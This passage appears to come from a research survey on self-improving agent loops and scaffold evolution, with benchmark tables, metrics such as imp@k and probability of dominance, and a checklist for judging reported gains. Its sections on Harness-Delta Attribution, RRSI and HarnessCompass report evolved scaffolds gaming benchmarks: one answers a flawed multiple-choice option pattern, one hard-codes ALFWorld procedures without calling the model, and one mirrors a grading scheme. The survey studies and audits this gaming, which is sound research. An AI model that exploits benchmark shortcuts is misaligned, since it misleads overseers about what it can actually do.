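| Second autocorrelation inequality (↑) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (↓) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (↓) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (↑) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
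| Ratio of distances between 16 points (↓) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles (↑) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (↑) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (↑) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the result for sequential sampling is closer to a draw than a win. But even a draw is a poor result for ShinkaEvolve, which has tens of settings while sequential sampling has three. The simple methods also finished in one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel.

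The comparison is weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve, whose budget is unknown and probably much larger. On the problem of touching spheres, all three $20 searches found far fewer spheres than AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets too, and cite a later study in which a very simple pipeline, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment, rivaled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

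### When the setup matters more than the search

The choice of prompt can make one search method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing some circles in the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they addressed mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve.

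The way the researchers posed a problem mattered even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat{f}$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For a certain class of functions, $A(f)$ and $A(\hat{f})$ cannot both be very small, and the problem is to find the largest constant $C$ for which this always holds:

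$$A(f)\,A(\hat{f}) \ge C$$

Any function gives an upper limit for $C$, so the search looks for one with a small product. AlphaEvolve and the three $20 searches built their functions from four standard curves, and all lowered the known limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With another $20 each, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This change to the problem's setup lowered the limit by more than ten times as much as the original search had.

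Restricting a problem, by contrast, lowered the results. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514 instead of about 2.64. These experiments cover only a few problems, but they suggest that methods often reach the limit of what the setup allows. People choose that setup, so a discovery made with such a system does not by itself show that its search method is good.

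### Evolved scaffolds on AIME questions

Gideoni and colleagues also tested scaffold loops, using questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Each scaffold could make up to ten calls to the small model GPT-4.1-nano per question. The 30 questions from 2024 guided the search, with three attempts at each, and the 30 from 2025 were the test. The researchers compared majority voting over five or ten answers with scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, Meta Agent Search and random sampling.

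Lange and colleagues had reported that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat majority voting. The scaffold uses seven calls: three "experts" answer the question, three reviewers criticize the answers, and a final call combines them. In the new comparison, the scaffolds from all three searches scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, and ended up below majority voting. Majority voting lost only about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder.

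Luck can plausibly explain the rest of the drop. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point takes more than 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be a little over 2 points. As calculated earlier, the best of 50 equally good candidates typically scores 2.2 standard deviations too high, or about 5 points here. The chosen scaffolds' scores on the 2024 questions did fall when the researchers gave them ten attempts per question. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was then no better than the one from random sampling, with a 49% chance of scoring higher in a single run.

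Gideoni and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is staged evaluation, in which only the top 20% of scaffolds get a longer test. They estimate this costs half as much as giving it to every scaffold. The second is for final results, where they recommend at least 300 attempts in total and a 95% confidence interval.

Their other proposal is to compare whole sets of runs instead of averages. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses 90% of the time. For more than two scaffolds, the researchers introduce the "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every alternative. If each of $M$ scaffolds has $N$ runs, this is:

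$$P(A_1 \text{ dominates}) = \frac{\text{number of combinations in which } A_1 \text{ scores highest}}{N^M}$$

A combination contains one run of each scaffold, and scaffolds that tie for the highest score share the credit. In this invented example, three scaffolds have two runs each, so there are eight combinations:

| Scaffold | First run | Second run | Average | Probability of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
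| A | 40% | 44% | 42% | 25% |
| B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 25% |
| C | 36% | 46% | 41% | 50% |

Scaffold C has the lowest average but the highest probability of dominance, because its better run beats every other run. With many candidates, the measure can therefore favor erratic scaffolds, the opposite of its effect in the two-scaffold example. Developers should also look at the average.

With both remedies, random sampling produced a scaffold that clearly beat the earlier ones on the test questions. But it performed only about as well as majority voting with ten answers, which needs no search.

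### Kaggle and programming contests

The simple methods also did well in Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition, and compared them with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of ten competitions, while random sampling beat it in only two. The first version of a program almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both simple methods.

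ALE-Bench consists of contest problems that have no perfect solution, such as planning efficient routes. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten of these problems. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a program, while the simple methods write a complete new one each time. Another is that each of ShinkaEvolve's programs builds on earlier ones, so a poor early choice can affect the whole search.

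These results show that elaborate rules for choosing parents and models added little at these budgets. That doesn't mean iteration is useless, because sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, and it did better than random sampling in mathematics and on Kaggle.

### Terminal-Bench: five attempts or five scaffolds

Wang and colleagues applied both controls to scaffold loops on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their starting scaffold gave the model a single tool for running terminal commands. They then compared four ways of spending five attempts per task:

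- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** gives each attempt a summary of the previous one.
- **Scaffold evolution** changes one scaffold shared by all tasks and tests each version once on every task. The researchers used the AHE system for this, but turned off the part that looks up scaffolds for the benchmark from outside sources.
- **Per-task evolution** changes the scaffold separately for each task, so it produces nothing for reuse.

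In one experiment, the agents never saw the benchmark's tests and had to judge their own work. In another, they learned whether each attempt had passed. The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
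| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Per-task evolution | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, scaffold evolution did slightly worse than leaving the scaffold alone. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%, so editing a scaffold based on the model's own judgment can hurt performance considerably. With tests, the evolved scaffold reached 79.0%, but most of this gain came from allowing five attempts. On single attempts, it scored 69.7%, only about 2 points above the starting scaffold.

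An evolved scaffold should be most useful on new tasks, where nobody has tests to choose between attempts. Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the final measurement. The starting and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the final tasks. Each of those 34 tasks counts for about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

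Five rounds is also a short search. The researchers doubled the budget with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best with scaffold evolution, but the evolved scaffold still scored 63.0% on the final tasks, compared with 63.3% for the original. This is some evidence that a longer search would not have helped, though it comes from only one model.

The edits were reasonable, such as reminders to check the result before finishing. But in per-task evolution, many of the edits recorded facts about a single task, such as which version of a program to install. These notes saved time on tasks the agent could already solve and rarely helped with the hardest ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a scaffold to improve, because current models need only a terminal and a short prompt for most of the tasks they can solve.

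### Long games, where evolution won

Wang and colleagues then chose long, unfamiliar games, where scaffold changes should matter more. The goal was to do well in each game rather than to find one scaffold for all of them, so they compared per-task evolution with sequential refinement.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual puzzles whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $a_{\text{human}}$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a_{\text{agent}}$, the level's score is:

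$$\min\left(1.15,\, \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that uses twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25. The experiment covered 25 games with up to 2,000 actions each. All versions in the table used VISTA, a scaffold designed for such games.

| What can change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's approach (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
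| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic triggers | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Evolving the full scaffold improved the average by about 80% with either model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the evolved scaffold scored higher than sequential refinement in 19 games and lower in four.

The gains came largely from tools the agents wrote for themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 per game and used them about 130 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols but misjudged their size. When it could change only its memory, it tried combinations for 1,415 actions and completed one of six levels. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols directly from the pixels, and it completed all six levels in 256 actions. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that searched for the shortest sequence of moves, which reduced the total from 271 actions to 104.

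The other benchmark was a set of five tasks from EdgeBench, in which the agent writes a program that plays a complex game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park. Both methods started from the developers' own coding agents and had 12 hours per task. Per-task evolution raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an overall improvement of about 11%. It scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons.

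The EdgeBench comparison has the stricter budget, because time spent editing the scaffold counted towards the 12 hours. In ARC-AGI-3, only game actions counted, so agents could write and run tools without using up their allowance. Some of the 80% may therefore come from extra computation, although better tools clearly helped in the games above.

Wang and colleagues suggest that evolution works better here because the games are hard enough to leave room for improvement, unfamiliar enough that the agent has to adapt, and give detailed feedback throughout. They do not separate the effects of these three factors. But per-task evolution roughly tied with the simple methods on Terminal-Bench and clearly beat them in the games, so the type of task seems to matter a lot. Each game had its own scaffold, so the results do not show that a scaffold from one game would help in another.

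### Harness-Delta Attribution

Ding and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much of a gain comes from each source. Harness-Delta Attribution starts from the search-set scores of the original scaffold, $S_{\text{original}}$, and the evolved scaffold, $S_{\text{evolved}}$. It compares them with the scores of two modified versions:

- $S_{\text{scaled}}$ is the score of the original scaffold with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. The original might, for example, make three attempts instead of two.
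- $S_{\text{cleaned}}$ is the score of the evolved scaffold without any shortcuts that exploit the benchmark. An AI agent looks for these shortcuts and disables them, and a person reviews the result.

The gain then has three parts:

$$T = S_{\text{scaled}} - S_{\text{original}}$$

$$O = S_{\text{evolved}} - S_{\text{cleaned}}$$

$$G = S_{\text{cleaned}} - S_{\text{scaled}}$$

The full gain, $S_{\text{evolved}} - S_{\text{original}}$, is the sum of the gain from test-time scaling ($T$), the gain from overfitting ($O$) and the residual ($G$).

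Meta-Harness evolved a scaffold for the small model Qwen3-4B on 48 SWE-bench tasks, raising the score by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The evolved scaffold made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, and giving the original three attempts instead of two gained 3 tasks. The evolved scaffold also warned the model whenever a repair added at least 12 lines or removed at least 8, because successful repairs in the search set were usually short. Disabling the warning lost 3 tasks. The remaining 7 tasks, or 54% of the gain, came from changes such as telling the model when an edit had not changed any file.

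Ding and colleagues analyzed 25 combinations of loop, model and benchmark, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain on the search set. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32% as the residual. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, as this breakdown of the 21 results shows:

| Benchmark | Results | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Residual |
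|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The most extreme overfitting occurred on ALFWorld. For a model with 0.8 billion weights, Meta-Harness expanded the scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code listed likely places for 47 kinds of object and contained fixed procedures, such as using the fridge to cool something. It solved every search task without calling the language model. It also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, because they follow the same rules. The program plays ALFWorld well, but its success does not show how well the model would work on other household tasks.

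LiveMath had a flaw that affected every set of questions. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and this option was always right. All three loops tested produced scaffolds that favored it. The flaw also appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions, and the smallest model's scaffold answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. A held-out set therefore does not reveal a shortcut if it contains the same flaw as the search set.

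The results look better on SWE-bench, where about 90% of the gain is left as the residual. But the residual is only an upper limit on genuine improvement, since it can include shortcuts that the audit missed and luck from picking the scaffold with the best score on only 48 tasks. For three of the five SWE-bench results, the method found no overfitting or gain from extra computation and assigned the whole gain to the residual. Two of these three scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

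Choosing the winner with a separate validation set helped somewhat. In 16 experiments with Meta-Harness, it raised the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six. Held-out gains were still usually smaller than the original gains on the search set.

### RRSI: limiting and pruning the edits

Other researchers have tried to prevent overfitting during the search. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, describe a loop that can edit any part of the scaffold but must follow strict rules about which edits it makes and keeps:

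1. A candidate can combine up to three or four edits in early rounds, but only one by the end. This makes it easier to tell which edit caused a change in the score.
2. A model reads the changed code before testing and rejects anything specific to the benchmark, such as task names or answers.
3. The researchers first run the original scaffold repeatedly to measure how much its score varies. If $\delta$ is this noise and $S^*$ the best score so far, a new candidate must score at least $S^* - \delta$.
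4. A candidate can use many more tokens only if its score improves enough to justify them.
5. The proposer is told to remove parts of the scaffold that have not produced a gain in recent rounds.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, each candidate made 178 attempts, and a difference of up to 3 successes counted as noise. The token limit allowed a candidate to use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional success. One candidate gained 7 successes and used 130% more tokens, which was below its limit of 185%, so the loop kept it. Another gained 3 successes, which was within the noise, and used 26% more tokens, so the loop rejected it.

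Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four other loops, including two recent ones called TTHE and HarnessX. All five loops started from the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.8 and searched on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The researchers then tested the finished scaffolds on three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | Average on three other benchmarks |
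|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

RRSI had the smallest gain on the search tasks and by far the largest elsewhere. Differences between the final scaffolds may explain this. Meta-Harness added a 730-word procedure that closely followed the legal benchmark's grading scheme. RRSI accepted only four of 32 candidate edits, and these made the agent check its finished files for problems such as missing values.

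The largest gain on another benchmark was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.4), on JobBench, a set of professional tasks. A second run of the whole search gave almost the same average on the three benchmarks, 43.7. In engineering design, where simulators grade the results instead of language models, RRSI gained 4.3 points on a benchmark it had not searched on.

In coding, the gain was again smaller outside the search set. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, RRSI raised the Terminal-Bench score by 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7%, but raised the SWE-bench Verified score by only 2.2 points.

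There is therefore good evidence that RRSI's gain holds on unseen tasks, but not that it holds at a matched budget. On the legal tasks, its scaffold used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the original. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain came from extra computation. They do not report what the original scaffold would have scored with 55% more tokens.

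### HarnessCompass on 450 unseen tasks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on unseen tasks. HarnessCompass searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and left the other 450 for the final measurement. It rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of project code. After a failure, it asks the agent what made the scaffold hard to use and keeps only the complaints that the record of the run supports. It develops instructions and executable code separately, then combines the useful changes.

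The researchers used GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, and added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Scaffold | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, only the rule against task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's feedback added | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Complete system | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The complete system solved about 40 more unseen tasks than the original scaffold, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A version with the rule against task-specific edits already achieved most of this gain. Adding the agent's feedback raised the search score but lowered the score on unseen tasks, so a developer looking only at the search set would have misjudged its effect.

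The finished scaffold also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the unseen tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, although the search had used only GPT-5.4. The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests likewise suggested that some scaffold improvements carry over between models. But Zhang and colleagues compared HarnessCompass only with AHE and the original scaffold, and did not give the original extra attempts. HarnessCompass also started from a very basic scaffold with a single terminal tool, which left obvious improvements to find.

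The advantage can be very small when the compared methods have the same budget. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports that the agent solved 65.7% of ALFWorld tasks with an evolved structured scaffold and 64.2% with either an evolved prompt or the original scaffold, a difference of two tasks.

### A checklist for reported gains

These questions help a reader judge a reported gain:

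1. **Did the final tasks influence the search in any way, including as a validation set?** *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) has a clean design, with separate tasks for the search, for checks during development and for the final test.
2. **How well does the original scaffold do with the same computation per task?** The comparison should include repeated attempts and, where feedback is available, attempts that revise earlier ones.
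3. **What does the budget leave out?** *HarnessForge* (2026) counts attempts at tasks but not the cost of writing new scaffolds. A limit on game actions or attempts can also hide differences in the number of tokens.
4. **Did every method have the same starting point?** The model, expert hints, initial program and formulation of the problem should all match.
5. **How often did the researchers repeat the search?** Testing one winner many times gives a better estimate of that winner's score, but does not show whether another search would find an equally good scaffold.
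6. **What did the loop add?** Reading the changes can reveal stored answers, rules that fit the grading scheme, or code that bypasses the model.
7. **Does the gain appear on a different benchmark?** New questions from the same source may share its flaws.
8. **How large is the gain compared with the noise?** The report should include a confidence interval and fresh test runs of the winner.

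## Testing whether the proposer itself gets better

A loop can produce an agent that does its tasks better without getting better at improving agents. In the example of the 50 broken projects, a tool that lists every use of a function helps the agent repair bugs, but it may not help a proposer work out why ten repairs failed. A proposer that starts keeping notes on failed ideas may write better scaffolds later, even though the notes don't directly repair any projects.

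A loop whose proposer never improves tends to slow down once it has found the easy changes. If the proposer also improves, each round can make later rounds more productive.

### Three tests of a proposer

Researchers have used three kinds of experiment to find out whether a proposer has improved:

1. **The frozen-proposer test** runs the loop twice. In one run, the improved agents write the next changes. In the other, the original proposer writes all of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed proposer was a test of this kind.
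2. **The transfer test** moves an evolved proposer to a new field and compares it with the original proposer there. Facts about the old tasks are of little use in the new field, so an advantage suggests a general skill at improving agents.
3. **The equal-cost test** gives two proposers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares how much each one gains per round or per dollar.

An equal-cost test must start both proposers from the same agent because improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose a loop gains 10 points in its first ten rounds and 4 in the next ten. The proposer may still have improved. If the original proposer would have gained only 2 points when starting from the round-ten agent with the same money, the new one is twice as productive.

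### Hyperagents: one program that edits all of itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines what the agents should change, and the system relies on a link between skill at coding and skill at editing agents. The link is weaker for skills other than coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not get better at rewriting its own software as a result.

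*Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026 and revised in November, removes the fixed procedure. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent and a proposer. The proposer can edit the whole program, including its own code.

In the initial hyperagent, the task agent sends the task to the model once and returns the reply. The proposer has a terminal, an editing tool and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. The language model, the evaluator, the tasks and the rule for choosing parents are outside the editable program.

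That rule is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, but it replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far. As a result, the rule can still separate good agents from very good ones late in a search.

The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median. On coding, 80 rounds raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. This gain is about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though the system tested here is more general and had no instructions written for coding.

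The other main experiment covered two fields in the same 100-round search. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's only task during the search was walking, while the final test asked for a reward function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows test scores with 95% confidence intervals.

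| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a frozen proposer | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
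| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the version with a frozen proposer in both fields. This is good evidence that the proposer improved, but the zeros in paper review make the improvement look larger than it was. The initial agent scored zero because its replies were not in the required format, which the researchers describe as a failure of the interface rather than a lack of ability. Random guesses in the right format would score about 50% if half of the papers were accepted, so much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 may come from fixing the format. The frozen proposer usually failed to make even this fix in 100 rounds.

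The robot results depend less on formatting. The full system's agents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, which raises its body higher than standing tall does. The hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine often got no further than rewards that made the robot stand tall.

For that customized version, the researchers rewrote the fixed procedure for each field. Hyperagents had a higher median in both fields, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only five runs per method, the results don't prove that Hyperagents is better than human customization or that the two are equally good. Hyperagents did, however, make the customization unnecessary.

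### Measuring a proposer with imp@k

*Hyperagents* also introduces a score for proposers called improvement@k, or imp@k. A frozen proposer starts from a task agent $A_0$ and writes up to $k$ new agents, each based on $A_0$ or one of its descendants. If $A^*$ is the new agent with the best validation score, then:

$$\text{imp@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A^*) - S_{\text{test}}(A_0)$$

Suppose the starting agent scores 0.20 on the test, and the proposer writes three new agents:

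| New agent | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Agent 2 has the best validation score, so imp@3 is 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18, even though agent 3 does better on the test. Another proposer that starts from the same agent and achieves an imp@3 of 0.05 is weaker by this measure.

Freezing the proposer ensures that the score reflects the skill it already has. But imp@k counts only the number of agents, not the computation used to write each one. A proposer that reads hundreds of old records before every change could score higher simply by using more of it.

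### Transfer to mathematics grading

For the transfer test, the researchers moved hyperagents from the search on papers and robots to a new field, grading solutions to olympiad problems. The score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. From each of the five earlier runs, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most, with less credit for gains that took many generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly judges agents by their descendants.

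| What the researchers transferred | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Proposer only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
| Both, from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the evolved proposer. Comparing the results of transferring the proposer with those of transferring the task agent rules out the possibility that the new agents simply inherited a good grading program.

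The evolved proposers had added two functions to their own code. One recorded every generation's score and compared recent averages with earlier ones. The other saved conclusions and plans. One saved note listed the reviewer from generation 55 as the most accurate but too harsh and the one from generation 64 as better balanced, with a plan to combine their strengths. Both functions help with almost any task, which may be why the proposers transferred so well.

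Formatting inflates these numbers too. The median starting agent scored zero in every version, and for the initial agent this was again because of the output format. An imp@50 of 0.630 therefore combines the gain from making replies readable with the gain from making grades accurate. There are four possible grades, so random guessing would score about 25% if all four were equally common. The evolved proposers probably did much more than repair the format, but the gain from more accurate grading was less than 63 points.

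The advantage also shrank in a longer search, where the proposers could keep changing for 200 rounds. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the initial one 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred hyperagents had been through up to 100 rounds of search before the comparison began. Earlier experience saved time in the new field, but there is little evidence that it led to a better final agent.

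The researchers also gave a transferred proposer a strong human-designed grader to improve. The grader's test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, or three more correct grades out of 100. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

In the main experiments, the researchers kept the rule for choosing parents fixed so that any gain would come from changes to the hyperagents themselves. In a preliminary experiment, they let hyperagents edit that rule too. They report early signs that the system can rediscover and adapt known search strategies, but leave open whether such a system can reliably find rules that beat carefully designed ones.

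### SelfSearch: improvement without benchmark scores

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) removed benchmark scores from the search in *SelfSearch*. In each generation, an agent reads records of earlier attempts to edit agents. These records contain the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the code changes. The agent then edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy performs the next generation's edit.

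SelfSearch omits two of the four steps of an ordinary loop, scoring candidates and discarding weak ones. None of its gains can have come from selection, so it is a useful test of the proposer.

The search follows two lineages for ten generations. One lineage's instructions emphasize new capabilities, such as better tools, while the other's emphasize changing course when a plan fails. Each lineage has access to the latest records from both. The researchers used a stronger model for editing and a cheaper one from the same family for the benchmark tasks.

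| Benchmark | Models | Initial agent | Capability lineage | Adaptive lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | GPT-5.6 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | DeepSeek V4 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | GPT-5.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
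| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | DeepSeek V4 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

Ten of the twelve evolved scores are higher than the initial one. The DeepSeek agents also cost less per task than the initial agent on all three benchmarks, so their gains did not come from spending more on each task. But some of the improvement came from fixing an obvious weakness. The initial agent, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, could change a file only by overwriting it, and both GPT lineages added exact text replacement within two generations.

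The searches cost $6.52 with GPT-5.6 and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues compared them with two loops that selected agents by their scores on ten SWE-bench tasks. SelfSearch did about as well for less money, but the budgets did not match, and scores on ten tasks are very noisy.

The experiment most relevant to the proposer is a frozen-proposer test on SWE-bench Verified. In one version, the initial agent wrote every change but still read the latest records. In another, the agents evolved but could not read records. The scores are averages over the two lineages.

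| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Frozen proposer | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

With the proposer frozen, the average success rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek. Each average covers 240 attempts, so these differences amount to four and seven successes. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of each difference would be 3 to 4 points. Using the same tasks for every version reduces that error somewhat, but each version comes from only one search per model family. The results are consistent with either a small improvement in the proposer or none. Each version would need roughly 1,100 attempts for a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error, and the researchers would still have to repeat the searches.

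The code changes show more clearly what a proposer can gain. In generation 6, a GPT lineage wrote a tool for reading long records of earlier edits. Later generations limited the length of its output, added filters, and linked each result to the tool call that produced it. The final agents used the tool on none of the 269 benchmark tasks. It was useful only for improving agents, so benchmark scores alone would have given no reason to keep it.

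### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

The company Weco AI announced its AIDE² system in July 2026 as the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more detail. All five authors work for Weco, which has a commercial interest in the results because it also sells a system that uses its AIDE search method to improve customers' code.

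The system has an inner agent, which works on research tasks by repeatedly rewriting code to raise a measured score, and an outer agent, the proposer, which rewrites the inner agent. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving programming-contest problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

Two rules make a false gain less likely. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both the model and running the code, so a new version can't score higher just by spending more. The inner agent sees only a public score, while the outer loop selects versions by a private score on separate data. In three runs, about a quarter of the graded versions that were rejected had beaten the current best on the public score.

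The main run produced 99 rewrites in eight days, and the loop accepted seven of them. The inner agent's private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's hand-tuned agent, the result of two years of work, scored 0.749. In two other complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The outer agent was the same hand-tuned agent throughout these eight days. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The main run therefore shows that the inner agent got better at research tasks, but not that the proposer improved.

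The initial inner agent always built on its best solution and included the full history of earlier attempts in each prompt. The final version chose among five general strategies, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewriting, and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaced the history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to about 50 times shorter than the initial agent's, depending on the benchmark, which left more money for further attempts.

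Some of the additions appear to have no effect. One rule penalizes solutions whose scores are far from the median of the leaders, to avoid choosing one that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

### How the evolved research agents did on other benchmarks

The researchers tested two evolved versions, from steps 47 and 85, on four benchmarks not used in the search. ALE-Bench has programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench has Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench has machine-learning research tasks. On WeatherBench 2, the agents improved a physics-based weather model. Higher scores are better, and the table includes standard errors.

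| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
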